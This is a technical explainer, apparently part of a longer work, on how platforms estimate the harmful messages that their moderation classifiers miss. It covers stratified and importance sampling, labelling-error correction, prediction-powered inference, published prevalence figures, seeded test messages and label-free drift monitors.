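A test set contains only messages that have already been collected. To learn how many harmful messages a classifier misses in live traffic, the operator has to search the messages it did not flag, nearly all of which are harmless.

### What flags, appeals and reports leave out

Reviewers who check only flagged content can count false alarms but not misses. Appeals don't reveal misses either, because they come from people whose content the operator removed, and someone whose fraudulent message got through has no reason to appeal.

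A test set can have this gap too. The hypothetical standard in the second section requires 400 newly labelled harmful messages per category each month. If the company takes them from the classifier's confirmed flags, the measured miss rate will be zero, however many harmful messages the classifier missed, because the test set will contain only messages it has already caught.

User reports reveal some misses, but not a representative sample of them. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling*, a 2026 paper by Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues at Pinterest, points out that users under-report many harms and that some users do not report content they went looking for. At Pinterest, the share of views that go to violating content correlates only weakly with the number of confirmed reports.

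Some platforms publish a proactive rate, the share of removed content that the company found before any user reported it. Suppose a platform removes 100 harmful posts, 97 found by its classifier and 3 reported by users, and misses another 100. The proactive rate is 97%, but the classifier has caught fewer than half of the 200 harmful posts. Facebook (2021), now Meta, reported a proactive rate of over 97% for hate speech and acknowledged that the figure does not show what the company misses.

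### A random sample of unflagged items

In this invented example, a platform handles 10 million items a day. Its classifier flags 10,000, and reviewers confirm 9,000 of them, a precision of 90%. The company then picks 10,000 of the 9,990,000 unflagged items at random. Labellers find that 5 are harmful, so

$$\text{misses} \approx 9{,}990{,}000 \times \frac{5}{10{,}000} \approx 5{,}000$$

$$\text{recall} \approx \frac{9{,}000}{9{,}000 + 5{,}000} \approx 64\%$$

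The estimate is imprecise because it depends on only five finds. If the company repeated the exercise, it might easily find two or nine. The 95% confidence interval for a count of 5 runs from about 1.6 to 11.7, which means between 1,600 and 11,700 misses, a recall between 44% and 85%, and a miss rate between 15% and 56%. The company therefore cannot tell from this sample whether the classifier meets a miss-rate limit of, say, 30%.

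Labelling 100,000 items and finding 50 harmful ones would narrow the range for recall to between 58% and 71%. The width of the range depends on the number of harmful items in the sample, but most of the labelling effort goes on harmless ones.

The calculation assumes that every unflagged item has the same chance of selection, including items that bypassed the classifier. The company should also draw the sample when the classifier makes its decision. If the company waits a week, users will have reported some of the missed items and reviewers will have removed them, so the estimate will be too low.

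### Stratifying by score

Many misses score just below the threshold. The company can therefore divide the unflagged items by score into groups called strata and sample a larger share of the items in the riskier strata. It estimates the number of harmful items in each stratum separately and adds the results. The table shows the 10,000 labels divided this way, assuming the true number of misses is 4,950.

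| Score of unflagged items (invented) | Items | Harmful | Labels | Harmful items expected in sample |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Just below the threshold | 90,000 | 2,700 | 2,000 | 60 |
| Middling | 900,000 | 1,800 | 3,000 | 6 |
| Low | 9,000,000 | 450 | 5,000 | 0.25 |

The standard error, the typical distance between an estimate and the truth, falls from about 2,200 misses to about 1,200. A simple random sample would need about 34,000 labels to match that.

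YouTube uses this method. It divides views into four strata by the video's score, plus a fifth for videos without a score, and every day it adjusts the sample sizes to the violation rates of the previous 90 days (Barnett 2021, *YouTube's Violative View Rate Methodology*). Barnett, an MIT statistician, tested the method on a hypothetical population in which 0.2% of views went to violating videos. With 4,000 sampled views, the standard error was 0.054 percentage points, compared with 0.071 for a simple random sample. Using nine strata reduced the error only to 0.052. Barnett also suggested that YouTube consider using the previous 30 days, because a 90-day average may not be very informative when violation rates are changing quickly.

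Stratifying assumes that the score is a reasonable guide to where the misses are. If the score comes from the classifier itself, the misses that matter most may be in the stratum the company samples most thinly. Suppose the classifier gives low scores to 3,000 examples of a new scam and lets them through. There are now 7,950 misses, but there is about a 15% chance that the 5,000 low-scoring items in the sample include no harmful ones. The estimate would then be about 4,500, and the usual formula would give a standard error of only 800, because it assigns no uncertainty to a stratum where no harmful items were found. A simple random sample of 10,000 would have only about a 3% chance of including no low-scoring harmful items.

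The estimate is still correct on average, since each harmful item found in the low stratum's sample adds 1,800 misses to it. But an operator that stops sampling this stratum to save money will never learn about the scam. The operator should therefore spend a substantial part of the labelling budget on low scores. It should also treat the number of misses in a stratum as uncertain even when the sample contains none, because finding nothing harmful in 5,000 of 9 million items is compatible with about 5,400 misses.

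### Importance sampling

Importance sampling gives every item its own chance of selection, so it needs no strata. Pinterest uses a version described by Dobi and colleagues. Item *j* has $C_j$ views and a risk score $s_j$ from the company's safety models, and its weight and chance of selection in each draw are

$$w_j = C_j^{\nu}\,(s_j^{\gamma} + \epsilon), \qquad p_j = \frac{w_j}{\sum_k w_k}$$

The settings ν and γ control how strongly the sample favours widely seen and high-scoring items. Pinterest sets both to 1. The small constant ε gives even an item with a score near zero some chance of selection. If $Y_i$ is 1 when sampled item *i* is harmful and 0 otherwise, the estimated share of views that go to harmful items is

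$$\hat{\theta} = \frac{\sum_i C_i Y_i / p_i}{\sum_i C_i / p_i}$$

Dividing by $p_i$ corrects for the unequal chances of selection, because an item that was 50 times as likely to be sampled counts one fiftieth as much. To estimate the share of items instead of views, the operator replaces every $C$ with 1. If the operator then samples only unflagged items, the result estimates the share of unflagged items that are misses.

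At Pinterest, harmful items were between 6 and 11.4 times as common in the sample when selection used the scores as when it used views alone. In a simulation with 10,000 labels, raising γ from 0 to 1 made the confidence interval about 46% narrower. Raising it to 4 made the interval 2.9 times as wide as at 1, even though a fifth of the sampled items were harmful. This happened because a few items with tiny selection probabilities had weights large enough to dominate the estimate.

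Very low scores for harmful posts have the same effect. If two harmful posts have equal views but one scores 0.9 and the other 0.001, then with γ at 1 the second is about 900 times less likely to be sampled and counts about 900 times as much if it is. If the classifier gives a whole type of harm such low scores, most samples will miss it and produce estimates that are too low, while an occasional sample will include it and produce an estimate that is far too high.

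Dobi and colleagues also simulated a deteriorating score. The estimates stayed accurate on average, but the intervals widened by 27% for moderate deterioration and 63% for severe. This is reassuring about gradual decline, but the simulation made harmful items' scores less distinctive in general. It did not create a group of harmful items with scores near zero, as a successful disguise would. Pinterest tracks the number of harmful items in each sample because the effective sample size, another common diagnostic, barely changed as the score got worse.

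Scores from an unrelated model would help, as would drawing, for example, half the sample by importance sampling and half at random. The labeller also has to be independent of the classifier, because a labeller fooled by the same disguise will mark a harmful item as harmless even when the sample includes it.

### Correcting for labelling errors

Even careful labellers make mistakes, and rare harms magnify the effect. Let θ be the true share of harmful items, *r* the share of them that labellers recognise and *f* the share of harmless items that labellers wrongly mark as harmful. The measured share is then

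$$\theta_{\text{measured}} = r\theta + f(1-\theta)$$

Solving for θ gives the Rogan–Gladen formula, which two epidemiologists published in 1978 for interpreting the results of medical screening:

$$\theta = \frac{\theta_{\text{measured}} - f}{r - f}$$

In the invented example, labellers marked 5 of 10,000 unflagged items as harmful, or 0.05%. Suppose they recognise 90% of harmful items and wrongly mark 0.02% of harmless ones. The corrected share is then 0.033%, which lowers the estimate of misses from 5,000 to about 3,300 and raises estimated recall from 64% to 73%. If labellers wrongly marked 0.05% of harmless items, the corrected estimate of misses would be zero, because labelling errors would account for all five items marked harmful.

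The correction therefore depends on knowing a tiny error rate precisely. To show with 95% confidence that *f* is below 0.02%, the labellers would have to label about 15,000 harmless items without an error. It takes less work to have experts recheck everything the labellers marked as harmful, which in this example is only five items. This removes harmless items that were marked as harmful by mistake, but it doesn't recover harmful items that the labellers overlooked.

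The formula also assumes that error rates are the same for all items, or at least that the company measures them on a representative sample. If widely seen posts are harder to judge, error rates from a convenient collection of old examples will be wrong. Pinterest therefore sends a random part of its daily sample to human reviewers. It normally reports the uncorrected figure internally and applies the formula when *f* reaches about a tenth of the measured share, or when the difference between machine and human labels approaches the smallest change the company wants to detect.

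### Combining human and model labels

A language model can label far more items than people can, but its mistakes carry over into the estimate. *Prediction-powered inference* uses a small set of human labels to correct a large set of model labels. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) gives the estimator in this form:

$$\hat{\theta} = \frac{\lambda}{U}\sum_{j \in \text{model only}} g_j \;+\; \frac{1}{L}\sum_{j \in \text{human-labelled}} (Z_j - \lambda g_j)$$

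Here $g_j$ is the model's label for item *j*, $Z_j$ is the human label, *U* is the number of items that only the model has labelled, and *L* is the number with both labels. λ controls how much the estimate relies on the model. At λ = 0, the estimate uses only the human labels. At λ = 1, the first term is the model's own estimate, and the second adds the average difference between the human and model labels.

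Suppose a language model labels a further million unflagged items in the invented example and marks 700 of them, or 0.07%, as harmful. On the 10,000 items that people labelled, it marks 6 as harmful. Four of these are among the 5 that people found, so the model has made two false finds and one miss. With λ = 1, the estimate is

$$0.07\% + \frac{5 - 6}{10{,}000} = 0.06\%$$

This means about 6,000 misses and a recall of 60%. The million model labels reduce the standard error by only about a fifth, because the correction still depends on three disagreements in the human sample. A more accurate model would help more than another million labels from the current model.

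The estimate is right on average for any λ fixed in advance, even if the model is biased, as long as the human-labelled items are a random sample of the same traffic. Skipping the correction is much riskier. *Prediction-Powered Inference* (2023) compared the methods on several real tasks, and the confidence interval from uncorrected machine predictions missed the true value in every one.

*No Free Lunch* (Mani, Xu and colleagues, 2025) proves that when the operator chooses λ from the same data, the corrected estimate can be worse than one from the human labels alone. The correction helps only if the model's labels correlate strongly enough with the human ones, and the required correlation rises as the number of human labels falls. For normally distributed data, it is at least $1/\sqrt{n-2}$, where *n* is the number of human labels, so 102 labels require a correlation of at least 0.1. An operator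 cannot rely on this threshold for rare harms, because 10,000 labels of which 9,995 are "harmless" are far from normally distributed. *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (Poulet and colleagues, 2026) gives formulas an operator can use to plan how many human labels are needed to detect a change of a chosen size. If the model's labels carry no information, that number is the same as without a model.

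Errors that the language model and the classifier share also limit this method. If both classify the new scam as ordinary conversation, none of the million model labels will reveal it, and the operator can find it only through the human-labeled sample.

### Counting views or counting items

A miss rate is a proportion of items, but social media companies usually count views. Facebook (2019) argued that content does harm by being seen, and compared its measure to testing the concentration of a pollutant in the air. Because Facebook samples views, a post seen a million times is a million times more likely to enter its sample than a post seen once.

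The share of posts that are harmful can differ greatly from the share of views that go to them. Suppose a platform has a million posts with 100 million views in total, and 500 of the posts (0.05%) are harmful. If each harmful post gets 10 views, together they account for 0.005% of views. If one of them instead gets 200,000 views, the share of views rises to about 0.2%, while the share of posts stays at 0.05%.

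Counting views suits public posts, where a missed post does more damage if more people see it. Private grooming messages or instructions for a weapon can do harm with a single reader, so it is better to count items. Counting views also makes it hard to calculate the miss rate, meaning the share of potential harmful views that the classifier failed to prevent, because nobody knows how many views the blocked posts would have had.

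The share of views that go to harmful content measures the harm that remains after all the platform's barriers have acted, not just the classifier. Facebook lists four reasons why people see such content: the company finds it too late, takes time to review it, wrongly leaves it up, or never finds it. The share also rises when people post more harmful material, even if the miss rate is constant.

### What the platforms publish

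Meta calls this share prevalence, and YouTube calls it the violative view rate. The table gives some published values.

| Platform and content | Period | Share of views |
|---|---|---|
| Facebook, violent and graphic content | April to June 2026 | 0.20% to 0.21% |
| Instagram, violent and graphic content | April to June 2026 | 0.14% to 0.15% |
| Facebook, adult nudity and sexual activity | April to June 2026 | 0.07% to 0.08% |
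| YouTube, all violations except spam | October to December 2024 | 0.08% to 0.09% |

The first three values are from Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026) and the last is from Google's *Transparency Report*. These values do not show which platform is safer, because the companies have different rules and Meta reports each category separately.

Meta estimates prevalence by having people label a sample of views. According to Meta's *Report of Management on the Internal Controls Over the Calculation and Reporting* (2022), at least two reviewers label each item and a third settles disagreements. Facebook's *Measuring Our Progress Combating Hate Speech* (2020) gave the first published prevalence of hate speech on Facebook, which was 0.10% to 0.11% for the third quarter of 2020. By the end of 2021 it was 0.02% to 0.03%.

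Recent trends are harder to interpret because Meta has changed how it labels the samples. In *Integrity Reports, Second Quarter 2025* (2025), Meta attributed an apparent rise in nudity on Instagram to better measurement and said that views of such content had not increased. In *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025), it said that new reviewer training largely explained increases in several categories. Instagram's figure for nudity then rose from 0.06–0.07% to 0.09–0.11% at the end of the year, and in *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) Meta again attributed the change to training and review.

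The same problem affects violent and graphic content on Facebook. Its prevalence was 0.06% to 0.07% at the end of 2024, according to Engadget's *Facebook sees rise in violent content and harassment after policy changes*, and about three times that in mid-2026. Meta's explanations over the period include more sharing of such content, efforts to remove fewer posts by mistake, reviewer training and real-world events. Outsiders cannot separate these causes using the published figures. In March 2026 Meta also announced that its next reports would use AI tools to help measure prevalence, so the measurement method may have changed again between the last two reports. A company that changes its labelling could avoid this confusion by labelling the same sample with both the old and new methods.

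**YouTube**'s violative view rate fell from 0.63–0.72% at the end of 2017 to 0.08–0.09% at the end of 2024. The rate excludes spam and livestreams, and Google's *YouTube Community Guidelines Enforcement FAQs* states that the confidence intervals do not account for reviewer quality. The narrow published ranges therefore reflect only sampling error. Policy changes also affect the rate. Google's *YouTube Community Guidelines enforcement visible changes* records a slight increase after YouTube tightened its gambling rules in early 2025.

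Pinterest uses language models as labellers, which has cut its labelling costs by about 95% and allowed it to measure prevalence every day. It keeps the absolute figures confidential. With 10,000 to 100,000 labels a day, depending on the policy, it can typically detect a week-to-week change in prevalence of 5% to 6.5%.

Dobi and colleagues compared several language models with a single human reviewer, using expert judgements as the correct answers. On one policy, Claude Opus 4.6's recall was 14 percentage points lower than the reviewer's, while Gemini 3.1 Pro's was 4 points higher, but with a false-positive rate 3.3 points higher. Switching labellers could therefore look like a change in users' behaviour. A majority vote of three models came closer to the human reviewer, with an F1 score 1.8 points lower on this policy and 0.6 points lower on a second. Three human reviewers voting together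 scored about three points higher than the single reviewer on both policies, so a single reviewer's labels also contain errors.

### What the audits checked

Outside reviews support the companies' calculations more than their labelling. The accounting firm Ernst & Young examined Meta's figures for the last quarter of 2021 and concluded that Meta had calculated them fairly and had suitable internal controls, but it expressly gave no opinion on whether Meta had labelled content correctly. According to Facebook's *An Independent Report on How We Measure Content Moderation* (2019), an earlier academic group also found the methodology sound but recommended additional metrics, similar to those that police use for crime.

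Google commissioned and paid for Barnett's review of YouTube. Barnett called the method statistically sound but did not have access to the data or code, and did not evaluate the classifier or the quality of the human reviews. The review's conclusion gives the violation rate as about 0.01%, but its table shows 0.18%.

To test the labels, an audit would have independent experts relabel a random part of the sample without seeing the company's decisions. Outsiders can also take their own samples. In October 2025 the fact-checking organisation Science Feedback and its partners measured misinformation on six large platforms in four EU countries. *What our second measurement says about misinformation on major platforms in Europe* describes the results as consistent with those from the first round. Such a study does not rely on the platforms' labels, but it applies its own definition of harm, so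 it can't directly confirm a platform's figure.

### Harms too rare to sample

A sample may contain no examples of the rarest harms. *Uncertainty Estimation for Community Standards Violation in Online Social Networks* (Torabi, Arora and colleagues, 2020) describes this problem at Facebook, which could label about 1,000 items a day for each policy. If one unflagged item in 100,000 violates the policy, a simple random sample of 1,000 items a day will contain a violation on only about one day in 100. A month's 30,000 labels will contain one only about a quarter of the time.

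The company can still report an upper limit. With no violations among 30,000 randomly chosen items, the upper end of the 95% interval is about 0.012%, roughly twelve times the true share in this case. Meta reports upper limits for some rare categories. For example, it reported that terrorist propaganda made up "at most 0.05%" of Facebook views at the end of 2021.

Bootstrapping, a common way to calculate the limit, estimates uncertainty by repeatedly drawing new samples from the labelled items. If none of those items is violating, none of the new samples will contain a violation, and the estimated uncertainty will be zero. Torabi and colleagues instead divide items into score ranges and add a small fraction of an imaginary violation to each range's count, so that some uncertainty remains even where no violations were found. In their experiments, the resulting limits covered the true value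 more reliably than bootstrapped limits did. Pooling labels over a longer period also helps, but it hides sudden rises, and Facebook's experts considered 30 days the maximum.

An operator may learn almost nothing about the miss rate from an upper limit on prevalence. The invented community in the second section receives a million messages a day, 40 of them grooming. If the classifier misses 10% of those 40, four get through. A random sample of 10,000 unflagged messages will contain at least one of them on only about 4% of days. For a 95% chance of seeing one, the company would have to label more than half of the day's messages. It could not afford to, and doing so would expose the private conversations of hundreds of thousands of innocent people.

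The substitute is to seed the traffic with harmful test items and count how many the classifier catches. Suppose the community sends 300 invented grooming messages between test accounts over a month, and the classifier misses 30. The miss rate on these messages is 10%, with a 95% interval of about 7% to 14%. If the classifier also catches 36 real grooming messages a day, the estimated number of daily misses is

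$$36 \times \frac{0.10}{1 - 0.10} = 4$$

This estimate holds only if real offenders write like the testers. If a fifth of real grooming messages use coded language that the testers don't know and the classifier always misses, the true miss rate is 28%, and more test messages of the same kind won't reveal it. Police, child protection groups and victims' reports can help the testers keep up, but seeding can't protect against unknown harms the way a random sample does when harms are more common.

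The company should send seeded messages along the same route as ordinary ones, and it has to keep them out of its training data and its statistics on real harm. It can also put some in the labellers' queue without telling the labellers, to estimate *r* for the Rogan–Gladen formula when real examples are too scarce.

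## Can drift be detected without labels?

Labelled tests are slow and expensive, so a company may run one only once a month. Between tests, the company still has every incoming message and every score from the classifier. A label-free monitor checks these data for signs that the classifier's performance has changed.

Process engineers use automatic diagnostics in a similar way between proof tests. A pressure transmitter can check its own electronics many times an hour and raise an alarm if its signal leaves the valid range. Diagnostic coverage is the share of dangerous faults that such checks find. In an invented example, a system develops 4 dangerous faults per million hours and diagnostics find 60% of them almost immediately, leaving 1.6 hidden until the proof test. With a yearly test and prompt repairs, the diagnostics reduce the average PFD from about 0.018 to 0.007, a reduction engineers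 can claim because they know how transmitters fail.

Without labels or statistics, the owner of a classifier can detect some changes by running the same few hundred messages through it every hour and comparing the scores with stored ones. A difference means that the model or something it depends on has changed. *I Can't Believe It's Not Robust* (2026) describes one such dependency. Some safety classifiers read embeddings, which are lists of numbers that another model uses to represent text. Their developers typically assume that updates to that other model will leave the embeddings nearly the same. Rerunning old messages would reveal a change in the embeddings but not a change in the traffic.

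### Identical messages, different labels

Suppose the invented filter from the first section again receives 100,000 messages and catches 90 of the 100 that are of the familiar harmful kind. It also lets through another 200 messages, all containing the phrase "tickets at the north gate". The people sending these could be selling concert tickets, or the phrase could be code for selling drugs.

| Invented example | Phrase means tickets | Phrase means drugs |
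|---|---|---|
| Messages and scores | Identical | Identical |
| Harmful messages | 100 | 300 |
| Missed | 10 | 210 |
| Miss rate | 10% | 70% |

The two cases differ only in P(y|x), the probability that a given message counts as harmful, and unlabelled messages contain no information about that probability. A monitor that uses only the messages and scores must therefore give the same answer in both cases, so it will be wrong in at least one, however many messages it processes. Somebody who has learned the code elsewhere could tell the cases apart, but that person would be supplying labels.

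*Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* (2022) proves that unlabelled data cannot determine a classifier's accuracy if P(y|x) may change freely. Every label-free method therefore relies on an assumption about the shift. According to *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (2026), methods for estimating performance commonly assume that P(y|x) stays the same. For a content filter, new code words, new insults and changes to the rules all violate this assumption.

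### Comparing old and new inputs

A two-sample test asks whether two sets of data could come from the same distribution. Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton (2018), in *Failing Loudly*, compared several versions on images. The owner takes one sample from a period when the classifier was working well and another from recent traffic. Tests work poorly on data with thousands of dimensions, so a model first reduces each input to a few numbers. For each of these numbers, the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test then finds the largest gap between the two cumulative distributions:

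$$Z = \sup_z |F_{\text{old}}(z) - F_{\text{new}}(z)|$$

The monitor runs one test for each of the *K* numbers it records per input, and raises an alarm if any test is significant at level α/*K*. This keeps the chance of a false alarm at or below α, for example 5%.

The best way to reduce the images was to use the classifier's own output probabilities. This method detected 19% of the simulated shifts from 10 new images, 47% from 100 and 79% from 10,000. When a shift affected only a tenth of the images, the detection rate was 54% with 1,000 images and 66% with 10,000.

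Drift in harmful messages is hard to detect without labels when those messages are rare. Suppose 0.1% of messages are harmful and a new disguise moves all their scores from high to low. The largest gap between the old and new score distributions is then only 0.001. For a gap that small to be significant at the 5% level, the classifier's owner would need about 3.7 million messages in each sample. With samples that large, the test would also detect trivial changes, such as people chatting more about football at weekends.

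Tests for drift can raise alarms over harmless shifts even when the data are carefully prepared. Rabanser and colleagues found a significant difference between the standard training and test sets of MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. The difference arose from slight variations in the shapes of the sixes, and their check for harmful shifts classed it as harmless. *Model Monitoring in the Absence of Labeled Data via Feature Attributions Distributions* (2025) argues more generally that tests on inputs can be too sensitive because they do not account for the model's performance.

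Two-sample tests also offer little protection against an attacker. Many different inputs reduce to the same few numbers, so a shift in the inputs can leave those numbers unchanged. Rabanser and colleagues thought such a shift unlikely without an attacker, and they did not propose their method as a defence against attacks.

### Estimating prevalence from flags

A second family of methods uses the number of flags to estimate how common harmful messages are. Lipton, Wang and Smola (2018), in *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors*, give the example of a classifier that finds pneumonia in X-rays. For several months it predicts pneumonia in 0.1% of patients, and then in January it predicts it in 5%. If pneumonia still looks the same on an X-ray, the classifier's error rates have not changed, and the true prevalence follows from

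$$q(\hat{y}) = \sum_y p(\hat{y} \mid y)\, q(y)$$

Here *q*(ŷ) is the share of new cases that receive prediction ŷ, *p*(ŷ|*y*) comes from old labelled data, and *q*(*y*) is the unknown share of each true class. With two classes, the solution is the Rogan–Gladen formula from the previous section, with the classifier in place of the labellers.

The method works even for an inaccurate classifier, under three assumptions. The members of each class must look the same as before, every class in the new data must appear in the old data, and the classifier's outputs must differ enough between classes for the equations to have a unique solution.

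The first assumption makes the method unsuitable for checking a miss rate. The invented filter in the first section flags 1,089 of 100,000 messages. If the number of harmful messages doubles to 200 and they look the same as before, it flags 1,178, and the formula correctly gives a prevalence of 0.2%. If the 100 extra harmful messages instead use a disguise that the filter never catches, it flags 1,088, and the formula still gives a prevalence of 0.1%, although misses have risen from 10 to 110. *Efficient Inference under Label Shift in Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (2025) presents a method meant to give more precise estimates under the same assumption.

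### Estimating accuracy from confidence

*Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* also proposes a practical method, average thresholded confidence. Suppose a classifier labels 92% of the old labelled messages correctly. The owner finds the confidence level that the classifier exceeds on 92% of those messages, say 0.8. If it exceeds 0.8 on only 88% of new messages, its estimated accuracy on them is 88%.

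A classifier can be highly accurate and still miss most rare harms, so the owner needs an estimate of the miss rate. *Estimating Performance for Safe Deployment of Machine Learning Models* (2026) extends the approach to precision and recall, but warns that the results may be inaccurate if the model's probabilities are uncalibrated. When probabilities are calibrated, about 20% of the messages given a 20% probability of harm are harmful. The owner can then estimate the number of misses by adding up the probabilities of all unflagged messages. For example, 1,000 unflagged messages with a probability of 2% each add 20 expected misses. However, if the classifier gives 500 harmful messages in a new disguise a probability of 0.1% each, they add only 0.5 to the estimate, although all 500 are misses.

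In recent work, the accuracy of label-free estimates varies with how well their assumptions hold. *Label-Free Performance Estimation of Deep Learning Based Radar Detectors in Time-Varying Environments* (2026) reports that most of its better method's errors were below 10 percentage points. Errors close to that size would be too large for checking a 10% miss-rate limit. *CAVA* (2026) presents a method that flags faulty labels in training data and estimates the precision of those flags without true labels. The estimate was within 1.5 percentage points of the actual precision on synthetic data that satisfied the method's assumption. On data with human annotations, it was 15 to 57 points too low, partly because the annotators' errors were concentrated on ambiguous images.

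### Disagreement between models

Models trained on the same data tend to agree on familiar inputs but may disagree on unfamiliar ones. Nguyen, Shui and colleagues (2025) use this in a monitor called D3M, described in *Reliably detecting model failures in deployment without labels*. They train a classifier whose last layer produces a range of plausible outputs for each input, and sample many alternative sets of predictions from it. On ordinary data, they repeatedly record the highest rate at which any of these sets disagrees with the main predictions. The monitor raises an alarm if the highest rate on new, unlabelled data is above, for example, the 90th percentile of the recorded rates.

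The table shows how often three monitors detected shifts known to harm the classifier, with the false-alarm rate set at 10%. BBSD applies a two-sample test to the classifier's outputs, and Detectron is an earlier method based on disagreement.

| Monitor | Photographs, 10 samples | Photographs, 50 samples | Tissue slides, 10 samples | Tissue slides, 50 samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BBSD | 7% | 12% | 16% | 87% |
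| Detectron | 37% | 83% | 97% | 96% |
| D3M | 40% | 74% | 89% | 99% |

D3M detected about as many of these shifts as Detectron, and it doesn't need the original training data after deployment. On a third dataset, of heart patients, its detection rate with 50 samples varied widely between runs, averaging 69% with a standard deviation of 33 percentage points.

D3M also kept a low false-alarm rate when the researchers trained a model to predict deaths from hospital records from before 2018 and applied it to later half-years, in which its performance barely fell. When they trained a model on adults aged 18 to 52 and then added older patients, performance fell clearly and D3M detected the shift.

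These results come from images and medical records, so they may not carry over to a content filter. D3M's alternative predictions differ only because of the last layer, and Nguyen and colleagues acknowledge that this makes the predictions less diverse. If the rest of the model represents a coded drug offer as an ordinary ticket sale, the alternative predictions may all be "harmless".

### Checking every day

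Repeating a test also makes a false alarm more likely. A daily test with a 5% false-alarm rate has a 79% chance of raising at least one false alarm in 30 days, if the results are independent. Sequential tests limit the chance of any false alarm, however long the monitor runs.

Many tests that check for drift continuously use an imaginary gambler who starts with one unit of money and bets that the data have changed. The test raises an alarm if the gambler's money grows twentyfold. The odds are fair if nothing has changed, so the chance of ever raising a false alarm is at most 5%. *Anytime-Valid Distribution Shift Detection via Predictive Rank Martingales* (2026) shows that, for its own test, any betting strategy fixed in advance keeps this guarantee, but a poor strategy detects fewer shifts.

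If the monitor keeps adding new messages to its reference sample, drifted messages gradually make later drifted messages look normal. A fixed sample avoids this, but some earlier tests that used one were slow to react when a shift followed a long stable period, which could easily happen to a filter when a new jailbreak appears. Liu, Prinster and Orabona (2026), in *Monitoring for Shifts at Unknown Times*, restart the betting strategy at intervals, and in their experiments the detection delay depended much less on when the shift occurred.

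This guarantee covers false alarms about whether the data have changed, but a real change may still be harmless. To monitor harm directly, *Sequential Harmful Shift Detection Without Labels* (2024) trains a second model to predict the first model's errors and uses these predictions in place of labels. The paper notes, however, that without labels from live operation, it is difficult to know how reliable an alarm is once the data have shifted.

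A few labels help considerably. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (Zhang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) describes a test on an image classifier as the images became noisier. At each time step, the new monitor received one image with its true label and 15 images labelled by another model. The classifier's average error passed the permitted level at step 600. The new monitor raised an alarm at about step 760, and a monitor that used only the true labels raised one at about step 800. A monitor without any labels raised no alarm during the experiment. In a similar test on a language model that answers questions, the error passed the limit at step 280, and the first two monitors raised alarms at about steps 500 and 530.

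Zhang and colleagues guarantee a limit on false alarms without assuming anything about the quality of the model that supplies the extra labels. However, their monitor is designed to detect lasting decline, so it tracks the average error since monitoring began. If a classifier's error rate is 2% for 300 days and then jumps to 12%, the average takes another 129 days to exceed 5%, and statistical uncertainty can delay detection further. An owner who uses such a monitor should restart it after each successful labelled test.

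### DriftGuard's five monitors

DriftGuard, the system for toxic comments by Xin and colleagues, combines five kinds of monitor and updates the classifier if any of them raises an alarm. The researchers tested it on two shifts, the first being the change over time from earlier comments to those of 2017 in the Civil Comments dataset (see the third section). For the second, they trained a classifier on a different set of comments and tested it on DynaHate, a collection of hate speech that people wrote to be difficult for classifiers. The table shows one measure for each kind of monitor, with alarms in bold.

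| What the monitor measures | Human labels needed | Alarm threshold | Civil Comments | DynaHate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Difference in overall text | No | 0.30 | 0.078 | 0.280 |
| Change in share of attacks on identity groups | Yes | 0.005 | **0.033** | Not available |
| Change in the classifier's uncertainty | No | 0.03 | 0.007 | **0.219** |
| Change in average predicted toxicity | No | 0.03 | −0.001 | **0.141** |
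| Change in share of comments that are toxic and missed | Yes | 0.005 | **0.012** | **0.131** |

On Civil Comments, the share of comments attacking people's identity rose by more than three percentage points, but the monitors for overall text, uncertainty and predicted toxicity raised no alarm. Only the two monitors that used human labels did. One of them, the monitor for missed comments, compared the classifier's decisions with the true labels, which a live service would not have straight away. Xin and colleagues suggest substitutes such as delayed reviews and disagreement between models, but their experiments don't show how well these would work.

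The DynaHate results are more encouraging for label-free monitoring because the classifier became visibly less certain. The measured difference in the overall text was also much larger than on Civil Comments, but it was still just below the alarm threshold of 0.30. The researchers describe that threshold as an operating choice, and a slightly lower one would have triggered the alarm.

After an alarm, DriftGuard retrains the classifier on 800 labelled examples, mainly comments that the classifier gets wrong or that are hard to classify. Recall for toxic comments rose from 0.845 to 0.878 on Civil Comments and from 0.711 to 0.852 on DynaHate. Based on the published figures, the false-alarm rate stayed at about 21% on Civil Comments, so that update improved the classifier, but rose from about 63% to 71% on DynaHate. The researchers had also used labelled DynaHate examples to choose a new threshold,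 aiming for a recall of 0.85, so part of the recall gain on DynaHate may come from flagging more comments.

The paper's comparison with retraining on randomly chosen examples is less reliable, because it includes two results that can't both be true on the same test set. On both datasets, the paper reports that the random method had lower recall but also missed fewer toxic comments as a share of all comments.

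### New harms in ordinary words

AdaptiveGuard, the rival system from the third section, has a detector for unusual inputs. The detector never reacted to two threats that used ordinary wording, false territorial claims and dangerous safety advice. Ming and colleagues report that it did react to the other four threats, but classed only 20% to 60% of the messages as unusual. It was therefore better at detecting that something had changed than at finding all the messages involved.

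Sangfor's monitor looks for unusual subjects as well as unusual wording. It converts each conversation into an embedding and measures the average distance to the 10 most similar training examples. It clusters conversations whose distance is above the 99th percentile of distances within the training data, and sends a cluster to human reviewers once it contains at least 30 conversations. The reviewers decide whether the cluster represents a new harm, a harmless change or noise.

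This could reveal a new subject that the classifier lets through, but it would miss a coded drug offer worded like a ticket sale if ticket sales are already common in the training data. A rare harm might also take weeks to produce 30 similar conversations.

### What an alarm can be used for

An alarm from a monitor is a good reason to run a labelled test early. In the invented example in the fifth section, noticing half of the sudden changes immediately halved the extra misses those changes caused. A monitor could provide some of that early notice. If it checked weekly and had a 10% false-alarm rate, it would also cause about five unnecessary tests a year, which a company could probably afford.

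The monitor can also help choose which messages people label first. Rabanser and colleagues trained a model to tell new images from old ones, then labelled the images it most confidently identified as new. Labelling a hundredth to a thousandth of the full sample was enough to approximate the classifier's accuracy well. For a filter, the owner should also label a random sample, because a miss rate measured only on the most unusual messages doesn't apply to all traffic.

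An alarm alone should not trigger retraining. The change may be harmless, and if it is harmful, the classifier's own labels may be wrong for the messages that matter. Meanwhile, the owner can take precautions that don't depend on the classifier, such as holding messages from new accounts.

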